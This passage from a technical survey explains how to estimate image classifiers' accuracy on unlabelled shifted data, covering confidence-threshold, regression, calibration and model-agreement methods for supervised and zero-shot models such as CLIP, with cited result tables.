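*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence over the new images. The estimate is correct if the model's overconfidence on some images cancels its underconfidence on others.

*Difference of confidences*, from a 2021 paper by Guillory and colleagues, corrects for the model's usual overconfidence by using a labelled reference set:

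$$\text{estimate} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}} + \bigl(\text{mean confidence}_{\text{new}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

It assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does. (The version that Garg and colleagues print starts from the reference error instead of the accuracy, so anyone implementing it should use the formula above.)

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts images instead of averaging their confidences:

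1. Run the model on the labelled reference set and measure its accuracy.
2. Find the threshold $t$ for which the share of reference images with a confidence above $t$ equals that accuracy.
3. Run the model on the new images. The share with a confidence above $t$ is the estimate.

A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which takes all the class probabilities into account and not just the largest.

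Suppose a model's confidences on ten new images are 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35. Their mean is 0.732, so average confidence predicts an accuracy of 73%. Suppose also that on the reference set the model has an accuracy of 78% and a mean confidence of 85%. The difference-of-confidences method subtracts this 7-point overconfidence from 73% and predicts 66%. If 78% of the reference images have a confidence above 0.70, ATC's threshold is 0.70. Six of the ten new images exceed it, so ATC predicts 60%.

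ATC counts predictions above the threshold as right and those below it as wrong. On the reference set, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right predictions below it, so ATC's mistakes cancel. The estimate for the new images is correct if the mistakes cancel there too. It is too high if the new images cause so many confident errors that they outnumber the right predictions below the threshold. For example, CLIP may confidently label a forklift "pallet" because that word is painted on it, and ATC would count the prediction as right.

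Collecting more unlabelled images reduces the sampling error of all three estimates, but not the error from a wrong assumption. With 1,000 images and an ATC estimate of 60%, the standard error from sampling the new images is only about 1.5 points.

### Results on supervised models

Garg and colleagues tested the methods on supervised networks. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for a DenseNet-121. They fitted a temperature on labelled reference images for every column except the first.

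| Shift | Average confidence, no fitted temperature | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, natural shifts | 22.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| FMoW satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
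| Living-17, familiar subclasses | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

ATC has the smallest errors in every row. On ImageNet's natural shifts, a method based on agreement between two models had an error of 6.2 points, slightly larger than the errors of average confidence and difference of confidences. Fitting a temperature improved average confidence the most, reducing its error by 12 points on those shifts. It usually improved ATC too, but on the artificial corruptions it raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

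All the methods estimate accuracy poorly on Living-17, in the last row. This dataset groups ImageNet's animals into 17 broad classes and tests the network on different subclasses from those it was trained on, as if a model had learned "dog" from terriers and then had to recognise greyhounds. Even ATC's estimates are wrong by 11 to 15 points. On a similar dataset of 26 classes of objects, its error on new subclasses was 18 to 20 points. A new type of forklift in a warehouse could cause similar errors.

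Garg and colleagues also analysed ATC in a simple two-class problem with two features. One feature always reveals the class, while the other, like the background of an image, is only correlated with it. ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much that correlation changes. But it overestimates accuracy if the first feature no longer takes its most extreme values in the new images, so that the classes lie closer together. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover shifts that make the objects themselves less distinct.

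### Learning accuracy from altered datasets

Another approach is to create many shifts artificially, measure the model's accuracy on each, and learn to predict accuracy from the properties of a dataset. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, proceed as follows:

1. Take a labelled "seed" set that resembles the training images but doesn't overlap with them.
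2. Make an altered copy of the whole set. Put the objects on new backgrounds cut from a random photograph, then apply three randomly chosen changes out of six, such as rotation, brightness and sharpness.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the copy. The labels are known because the objects are the same.
4. Describe the copy by the statistics of its feature vectors.
5. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the description.
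6. Describe the new, unlabelled set in the same way and read off the predicted accuracy.

The simplest description is the Fréchet distance $d$ between the copy and the training set, with features from the classifier itself. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of each set's feature vectors, then

$$d = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

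The linear version fits accuracy as $w_1 d + w_0$, where $d$ is the distance. This works to a degree because distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about -0.91 across the altered copies. A second version feeds the distance, the mean vector and a condensed form of the covariance matrix into a small neural network.

Deng and Zheng tested both versions on a digit classifier and on a ResNet-50 for 12 classes of everyday objects. The table compares the two versions with the share of images on which the model's confidence is above a fixed threshold. All values are accuracies in percent.

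| Test set | True accuracy | Linear regression | Neural network | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

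The neural network's estimates are within about 4 points of the true accuracy on all five sets. A fixed threshold of 0.7 does better on the three photographic sets but fails on the digits. Without labels, nobody could know that 0.7 was a better choice than 0.9. ATC addresses this by choosing the threshold on reference data.

Linear regression underestimates accuracy by almost 14 points on Caltech, whose photographs show prominent objects against plain backgrounds. These photographs differ greatly from the training photographs but are easy to classify, so a large distance doesn't always mean low accuracy.

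The method assumes that the artificial changes cover the real shift. Deng and Zheng warn that if the new set has different classes or consists of deliberately misleading images, the regression still returns an estimate, but it will be wrong. Garg and colleagues tested a related method, a regression on the difference of confidences, on Living-17. They fitted it on shifts with familiar subclasses and applied it to shifts with new ones. The regression cut the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without regression.

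For a zero-shot classifier, a tester could alter a labelled reference set in the same way and use the image encoder's vectors as features. Swapping backgrounds also requires an outline of each object. Since Deng and Zheng's results come from supervised models with 10 or 12 classes, the tester would first need to check the regression on labelled shifted sets.

### What changes for zero-shot models

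A zero-shot model has no labelled source set, so a reference set such as ImageNet's validation set has to take its place, as with confusion matrices. The match is looser than for a supervised model because confidence also depends on the user's choices.

The first of these is the temperature. In the earlier "dog" example, changing it raised the confidence of the same prediction from 51% to 95%. Average confidence can therefore take almost any value until the temperature is fitted to labelled images.

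This affects ATC less because its threshold moves with the confidences. With two classes, temperature has no effect on ATC because it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence. With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose image 1 has one rival class whose score is 1 below the top score, and image 2 has ten rivals whose scores are each 2 below. The model's confidences are 73% and 42%. Multiplying all the scores by 4 raises the confidences to 98.2% and 99.7%, so the model is now more confident about image 2.

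The class list matters even more. The largest of $K$ probabilities can't be less than $1/K$, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and about 0.33 for the warehouse's three. If a tester fits a threshold of 0.30 on ImageNet and applies it to the warehouse, every image exceeds it and ATC predicts 100% accuracy. The tester therefore has to fit the threshold on labelled images classified with the same list. Catalogue photographs of forklifts, pallets and people could serve as the reference set, and ATC would then have to handle the shift from catalogue to camera.

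Prompts affect the similarities and therefore the confidences, so a tester should choose the prompt template before fitting anything and refit after changing it. *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026), which expresses uncertainty as a range of probabilities, argues that for models like CLIP the uncertainty should also reflect the choice of labels and prompts. A single confidence value doesn't include this uncertainty. Running the estimate with several reasonable prompts gives at least a rough idea of how large it is.

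### How well calibrated zero-shot models are

Studies of calibration provide indirect evidence about average confidence. Over a whole test set, gaps between confidence and accuracy in opposite directions can cancel, so the error of average confidence is never larger than the expected calibration error:

$$\bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

A calibration error of 0.05 on a test set means that average confidence is wrong by at most 5 points on that set.

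*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that CLIP was well calibrated. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested this on a much larger set of models: 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models without language training. They found that the earlier result held mainly for CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data. Models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million pairs were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

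With a temperature fitted for each model on half of ImageNet's validation set, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, both on ImageNet and on shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, the fitted temperature lowered CLIP's calibration error but did not clearly improve calibration for the other models.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) is the extended version of the study. It covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models and adds BLIP, SigLIP and ViTamin, a CLIP-type model with a different image encoder. The table shows some of the larger models, with accuracy in percent and calibration error in points.

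| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, original temperature | Calibration error, fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 68 | 17 | 6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CommonPool-XL | 72 | 3 | 4 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75 | 7 | 4 |
| BLIP-2 | 53 | 14 | 8 |
| ViTamin-L | 79 | 21 | 17 |

The same encoder has a calibration error of 3 points when trained on one dataset and 17 when trained on another, so a result for one CLIP model is weak evidence about another's calibration. ViTamin-L is the most accurate model in the table and the worst calibrated, even with a fitted temperature. The smaller BLIP model also has an error of 8 points after fitting. A temperature fitted for one of BLIP's two classification routes shouldn't be used for the other.

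Prompt wording affected calibration less than training data did. Tu and colleagues first reported that a single template gave lower accuracy but better calibration than OpenAI's 80 templates. In the extended version of their paper, one template and 80 give the same calibration error after rounding, 5 points for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 8 for its ResNet-50. The ViT-B/16's error ranged from 5 to 7 points across seven prompt sets, including several written by language models. With a fitted temperature, it was 6 points for all seven.

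The first version states that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have lower calibration error, but the second states that they have higher error on every test set. Both describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which only makes sense if fine-tuning raises calibration error, so the first statement is probably a mistake. Both versions report that zero-shot models are better calibrated than fine-tuned models after temperature fitting.

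Tu and colleagues also compared the models on ImageNet photographs labelled by what makes them unusual. They tested whether a model's accuracy on unusually small objects, for example, was higher than its overall accuracy would predict. By this measure, CLIP models beat the others on six of ten factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. The training data mattered here too. LAION models did better on shape, while OpenAI's did better on pose and background.

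A warehouse camera mounted under the ceiling sees objects from above and often partly hidden, which lowers the model's accuracy. An estimate based on confidence will reflect this loss only if confidence drops too. To check whether it does, one can split a labelled sample by pose and visibility and compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

### Carrying a temperature over to other data

A user without labelled images of the new kind has to fit the temperature on another dataset. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied how different that dataset can be from the new images, using 35 vision-language models, including CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP variants.

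With a temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs, the average calibration error fell to about 5 points for the vision-language models, while for ImageNet-trained models it rose to about 15. The classes used for fitting didn't have to match the test classes. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small images) or on DomainNet's photographs considerably reduced the error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" and testing on narrow ones such as "backpack", or the reverse, was only slightly worse than fitting on classes at the same level as the test classes.

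A temperature probably transfers between class lists better than an ATC threshold because it acts before the softmax, which then adjusts the probabilities to the number of classes. The threshold applies after the softmax, to the probabilities themselves. For a new class list without labelled images, average confidence with a temperature from another list is therefore more sensible than ATC with a threshold from another list.

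The fitting set can also be small. Calibration error stopped falling after about 40 to 50 random images, even for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of which don't appear in such a sample. This is plausible because a temperature is a single number. Methods that fit separate parameters for each class don't transfer to a new class list, and one of them, vector scaling, needed about 5,000 images.

A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen hand-written template also worked for the other hand-written templates and for prompts generated by a language model.

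Image similarity was a poor guide to choosing the fitting set. The Fréchet distance between the fitting set and the test set was only weakly related to the calibration error, and how well their class lists matched also mattered. Photographs that resemble the test images but show unrelated classes may therefore be a worse fitting set than images of the right classes in another style.

### A direct test on zero-shot models

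Tu and colleagues also measured the gap between zero-shot models' average confidence and their true accuracy on four groups of classes from ImageNet-Sketch. They compared the models' original temperatures with temperatures fitted on synthetic images. They generated one image per class with Stable Diffusion, using class descriptions from GPT-3, so the fitting needed no hand-labelled images. The table gives the mean absolute error over the models, in percentage points.

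| Classes | Original temperature | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Entity-30 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Living-17 | 21.9 | 11.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Average | 16.5 | 6.4 |

The estimation errors are almost equal to the calibration errors on the same data, which average 17 points before fitting the temperature and 7 after. The calibration error is an upper bound on the estimation error, by the inequality above, so most of the gaps between confidence and accuracy must have had the same sign, and little cancelled out. A single temperature can correct much of this kind of error, but on the animals of Living-17 more than half of it remained.

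The fitted temperature also made the models' ranking by average confidence closer to their ranking by true accuracy. Ranking models is a separate problem, though, with its own scores, such as SoftmaxCorr.

This test covers only average confidence. Garg and colleagues found ATC's large advantage on supervised networks with a matching reference set, and it may not carry over to a zero-shot model with a borrowed reference set. Sketches are also fairly common on the web, and a temperature fitted on ordinary pictures could be much further off for thermal images or X-rays.

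If the true accuracy is around 60%, labelling 40 random images and counting the correct predictions would also give an average error of about 6.4 points. With the original temperature, average confidence estimated accuracy only about as well as six labelled images would.

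## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

If two models predict different classes for an image, we know without a label that at least one of them is wrong. We can't learn this from one model's confidence. The models' agreement is the share of images on which they predict the same class. Two models can make the same mistake, and agreement alone is a poor estimate of accuracy and a weak score for ranking models. Comparing agreement on the reference set with agreement on the new images is much more useful.

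### Agreement-on-the-line

Accuracy-on-the-line would let us predict a model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy, but fitting the line takes labels for the shifted set. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit it without those labels. For pairs of neural networks, they plotted agreement on the reference set against agreement on the shifted set, using the probit scale. The agreements fell near a line when the accuracies did, and only then, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

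The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect at least three models for the same classes, preferably many more, with a wide range of accuracies.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the labelled reference set.
3. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the reference images and on the new images.
4. Fit a line to the pairs:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{ref}}) + b$$

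5. Check that the pairs lie close to the line. If they don't, distrust the estimate.
6. Put each model's reference accuracy into the same line:

$$\text{estimate} = \Phi\bigl(a\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}}) + b\bigr)$$

Suppose three pairs of models agree on 85%, 75% and 65% of the reference images, and on 70%, 58% and 48% of the new ones. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about -0.4. For a model with a reference accuracy of 80%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.842$, and $0.9 \times 0.842 - 0.4 = 0.357$. Since $\Phi(0.357) = 0.64$, the method predicts an accuracy of 64% on the new images.

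ALine-D, the second method, also uses the individual pairs. For models $i$ and $j$, let $A$ stand for accuracy and $G$ for agreement, both on the probit scale. If both follow the same line, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{\text{new}}_i + A^{\text{new}}_j\bigr) = G^{\text{new}}_{ij} + a\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{\text{ref}}_i + A^{\text{ref}}_j\bigr) - G^{\text{ref}}_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without new labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and least squares finds the unknown accuracies that best fit all the equations. If one model disagrees with the others on the new images more than the line predicts, ALine-D lowers its estimated accuracy, while ALine-S makes no such adjustment.

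Baek and colleagues tested 50 models on ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 on each of the other shifts. The table compares the slopes of the two lines and gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. ATC is the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues.

| Shifted set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, agreement | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
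| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

When the agreements form a line, ALine-D and ATC have similar errors, and ALine-D is better mainly on weak models, whose accuracy ATC tends to estimate poorly. ALine-D is unreliable on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, as the low $R^2$ indicates, and confidence methods have no such check. Even so, ALine-D's error was less than half of ATC's on both datasets.

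However, the agreement and accuracy lines can differ even when $R^2$ is high. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreements fit a line almost perfectly, but the accuracies follow a slightly different line. For a model with 90% reference accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80% and the accuracy line predicts 76%.

The method does not require training 150 separate networks. Baek and colleagues saved copies of one network at regular intervals during training and treated them as separate models. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The type of model matters more, because nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods can lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks while their agreements follow a different line. Baek and colleagues offer no theory for why neural networks behave differently, so the method is supported only by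 results on the kinds of model and shift that they tested.

### Linear classifiers on CLIP features

The models have to make sufficiently different mistakes. If they always predict the same class as one another, every pair agrees on 100% of the images in both sets, and agreement can't be used to estimate accuracy. If the models differ a little, but no more on the new images than on the reference images, the agreement line is the diagonal, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

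This is a danger for classifiers built on a shared pretrained model. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, trained linear classifiers on the image vectors from one frozen CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. They varied one thing at a time: the random starting weights of the linear layer, the order of the training images, or the subset of training images (a random 10% for each classifier). They also stopped training at different times to get a range of accuracies.

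All three kinds of variation produced a strong linear trend in agreement, but the agreement line matched the accuracy line only when the models differed in their random starting weights. With the other two kinds, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal. The table gives ALine-D's percentage error on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions. Percentage error is the absolute error divided by the true accuracy, so 14.6% means about 9 points if the true accuracy is 60%.

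| What varies between the classifiers | Percentage error |
|---|---|
| Starting weights of the linear layer | 14.6 |
| Order of the training images | 37.0 |
| Subset of the training images | 35.9 |

In this kind of failure, the agreements still form a line, but it is the wrong one. The $R^2$ check can't detect this because it only tests whether the agreements form a line.

A plausible reason the starting weights matter is that brief training changes them mostly in the directions in which the training images vary. The rest of the random start would stay unchanged, with little effect on images like the training ones, but would make the classifiers disagree on unfamiliar images. When Saxena and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any of the three kinds of variation was enough.

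They then compared ALine with ATC, using CLIP classifiers with random starting weights. They treated an $R^2$ of 0.95 as the minimum for trusting the method. The errors below are again percentage errors.

| Shifted set | $R^2$, agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions that pass the check | above 0.95 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | above 0.95 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
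| FMoW | above 0.95 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| OfficeHome, art | above 0.95 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 |
| OfficeHome, product photos | above 0.95 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, glass blur | 0.93 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25.3 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 6.5 |

ALine is far better than ATC on OfficeHome's changes of style, but worse on ImageNet-V2. The cut-off needs to be strict, because an $R^2$ of 0.93, which would look like a good fit on a graph, came with an error of over 60%. On Camelyon17, the check again shows no linear relationship to rely on. The estimates there were still fairly close, so a low $R^2$ means that the error is unknown, not necessarily large.

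A user with a few labels could copy this set-up. On CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues found that the agreement and accuracy lines also matched for linear classifiers trained on only ten images per class. But the estimate applies to the trained classifiers, not to zero-shot CLIP.

### Why zero-shot models are different

A zero-shot classifier uses the text vectors of the class sentences in place of a trained last layer, so it has no starting weights to vary. The same model with the same prompts gives the same predictions every time, so getting different predictions requires changing the prompts or the model.

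No published test seems to have used prompts as the source of variation, and indirect evidence suggests that changing the prompt produces too little of it. In the consistency test by Ge and colleagues, the share of images on which all of a CLIP model's predictions matched was only about 6 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, while accuracy was almost 20 points lower. Agreement also fell less than accuracy when only the order of the training images varied, which made the method's estimates inaccurate.

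Different encoders vary more. *Unveiling Backbone Effects in CLIP* (Rodriguez-Opazo, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested five of OpenAI's CLIP models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The best model was right on 37,766 images, all five were right on 21,593, and at least one was right on 42,644. All five were wrong on the remaining 7,356. If the models had made errors independently at their individual rates, we would expect all five to be wrong on about 215 images.

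Some of this overlap comes from images that are mislabelled or hard for any model, and supervised networks share errors too. Shared errors are harmless as long as agreement falls along with accuracy when the images change. But models trained on similar web captions may also share their errors on the new images, in which case their agreement stays high while their accuracy drops.

Using models with different training data reduces this problem, but such models can lie on different accuracy lines. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, tested 36 supervised and 39 vision-language models. On ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two groups formed separate lines. A single line fitted to both would tend to be too low for the vision-language models and too high for the supervised ones.

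The same work applied ALine to the mixed pool, the closest thing to a direct test with different encoders. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALine-S | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ALine-D | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Average confidence, fitted temperature | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

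Average confidence was at least slightly better than ALine-S on every set except ImageNet-A, and ALine-D did worst on four of the five. The test is somewhat unfair to ALine because Shi, Gare and colleagues replaced the probit scale with one that stretches each measure to run from 0 to 1, which may make the line fit less well. This rescaling also means that the errors may not correspond exactly to percentage points. The pooled errors are also weak evidence about a pool that contains only zero-shot models, for which their appendix lists separate results.

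Their own method predicts accuracy on shifted data from the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet, measured by how far apart the predicted and correct classes are in WordNet. Its errors on the four harder sets were only 0.05 to 0.11. However, fitting the line that relates severity to accuracy requires other models' accuracy on the shifted data, which can't be measured without labels.

Even if the pool contains only vision-language models, they may fall on several lines. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP models on a different task, detecting images that belong to none of the classes. They found that performance rose with ImageNet accuracy among models from the same training source, but at equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data beat LAION-trained ones in three of the five scenarios.

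Saxena and colleagues warn that the method fails when different pretrained checkpoints are used zero-shot. Their evidence comes from checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a language model, answering questions about texts, so it is a reason for caution about CLIP but does not show that the method fails there.

Anyone trying the method on zero-shot models should probably use many encoders of different sizes, all trained on one dataset and given the same prompts, such as the LAION models in OpenCLIP. Before applying it to unlabelled images, they should check on several labelled shifted sets that the agreement line matches the accuracy line. A high $R^2$ on the unlabelled images is necessary for the method to work, but it isn't sufficient.

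### A vision-language model as the reference

Agreement can also work in the other direction, with a vision-language model helping to judge a supervised one. The simplest version treats CLIP's predictions as if they were the correct labels. If CLIP is right about an image, the supervised model agrees with it exactly when the supervised model is right too. Agreement and accuracy can therefore differ only because of images that CLIP gets wrong:

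$$\bigl|\text{agreement with CLIP} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \text{CLIP's error rate}.$$

FRAP (Fused Reference Alignment Prediction), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combines both models' probabilities instead of trusting CLIP's labels:

1. Run the supervised model and CLIP on the new images.
2. Choose the temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities as close as possible, on average, to those of the supervised model. The measure of closeness is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
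3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
4. Compute a score, $\sum_k p_k\, \hat{p}_k$, where $p_k$ is the supervised model's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ the weighted average.
5. Set a threshold for the scores on the labelled reference set, as ATC does for confidence. The share of new images below it is the estimated error rate.

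Suppose the supervised model gives class A a probability of 90% and class B 10%. The score is 0.78 if CLIP gives A 80%, but 0.56 if CLIP gives B 80%. With a threshold of 0.65, FRAP counts the prediction as right in the first case and wrong in the second. ATC would treat both cases alike, because the supervised model's confidence is the same.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on supervised networks in 18 settings, with CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the reference model. The table gives some of the errors, in percentage points. COTT, the strongest baseline, compares the model's probabilities with the class shares of the reference set and uses a threshold.

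| Shift | ATC | COTT | CLIP's labels taken as correct | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new images | 12.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch | 2.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 2.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| FMoW | 2.6 | 8.8 | 40.9 | 3.4 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 11.1 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subclasses | 9.7 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Average of all 18 settings | 8.5 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

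Plain disagreement between two supervised networks has an average error of 14.9 points. FRAP has the lowest average error in the main comparison, but its lead over COTT is tiny and comes from the four settings based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over the other 14 settings, the average errors are 6.9 points for FRAP, 6.7 for ATC and 5.2 for COTT.

CLIP's labels alone work very well for the new subclasses of Living-17 and Nonliving-26, but they fail badly on satellite images. FRAP avoids that failure but loses much of the benefit where CLIP is reliable.

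Removing the threshold raises FRAP's average error from 6.5 to 10.0 points. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's. Most of FRAP's performance therefore comes from the supervised model's own confidence and the threshold, while CLIP's probabilities reduce the average error by about 1.6 points. Matching the temperatures hardly matters for CLIP, since a fixed temperature of 0.01, close to the one CLIP learned in training, gives an error of 6.6. For SigLIP, matching raises the error to 7.3 points, from 5.7 with a fixed temperature, which is the best average of any version.

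None of these experiments estimates the accuracy of the vision-language model itself. A user could swap the roles and use a supervised model to estimate CLIP's accuracy, but in a warehouse there may be no supervised model for the right classes. A second zero-shot model could serve as the reference, but the bound above would then depend on that model's error rate, which is also unknown, and the two models may share errors.

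Disagreement between two zero-shot models sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, without any assumption about the shift. When they disagree on an image, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of images they disagree on. If they disagree on 30% of the warehouse's images, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. There is no similar lower limit, because both models could be wrong on every image where they agree.

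## Ranking models on unlabelled images

Choosing the most accurate of several models is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still ranks the models correctly. But a score that ranks models perfectly may not show how accurate they are. If three models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rank correlation between score and accuracy is 1 whether their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60% or 30%, 20% and 10%.

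Most studies judge a score by its rank correlation with true accuracy, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring model is a good one. Suppose a score ranks 100 models correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is still 0.94, but a user who picks the top-scoring model gets the worst one. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026), which deals with choosing models from class names alone, therefore measures regret, the gap in accuracy between the chosen model and the best one.

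### How SoftmaxCorr works

A good model should be confident about individual images, and it should also predict each class about as often as the class occurs. Average confidence reflects only the first property. SoftmaxCorr, a score introduced by Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, combines both:

1. Run the model on the $N$ unlabelled images and write its class probabilities into a matrix $P$, with one row per image and one column per class.
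2. Compute the class correlation matrix $C = P^\top P / N$. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the average product of the probabilities of classes $i$ and $j$. A model that often hesitates between "dog" and "fox" has a large entry for that pair.
3. Run a large CLIP model (ViT-bigG/14-CLIPA) on the same images and average its probabilities to estimate the class distribution. Put the estimated shares on the diagonal of a reference matrix $R$, and zeros everywhere else.
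4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{SoftmaxCorr} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} R_{ij}}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}$$

The following table shows the score for two classes, A and B, with equal shares, so that both diagonal entries of $R$ are 0.5.

| The model's predictions | Diagonal of $C$ | Other entries of $C$ | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
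| half A and half B, all at 100% confidence | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| half A and half B, all at 90% confidence | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| half A and half B, all at 70% confidence | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| A for every image, at 100% confidence | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every image | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The score is lower for a model that puts every image in one class and for a model that is completely uncertain. But a model that confidently calls every A a B and every B an A scores 1 with an accuracy of 0. It has the same matrix $C$ as a perfect model, because swapped labels can't be detected from predictions alone.

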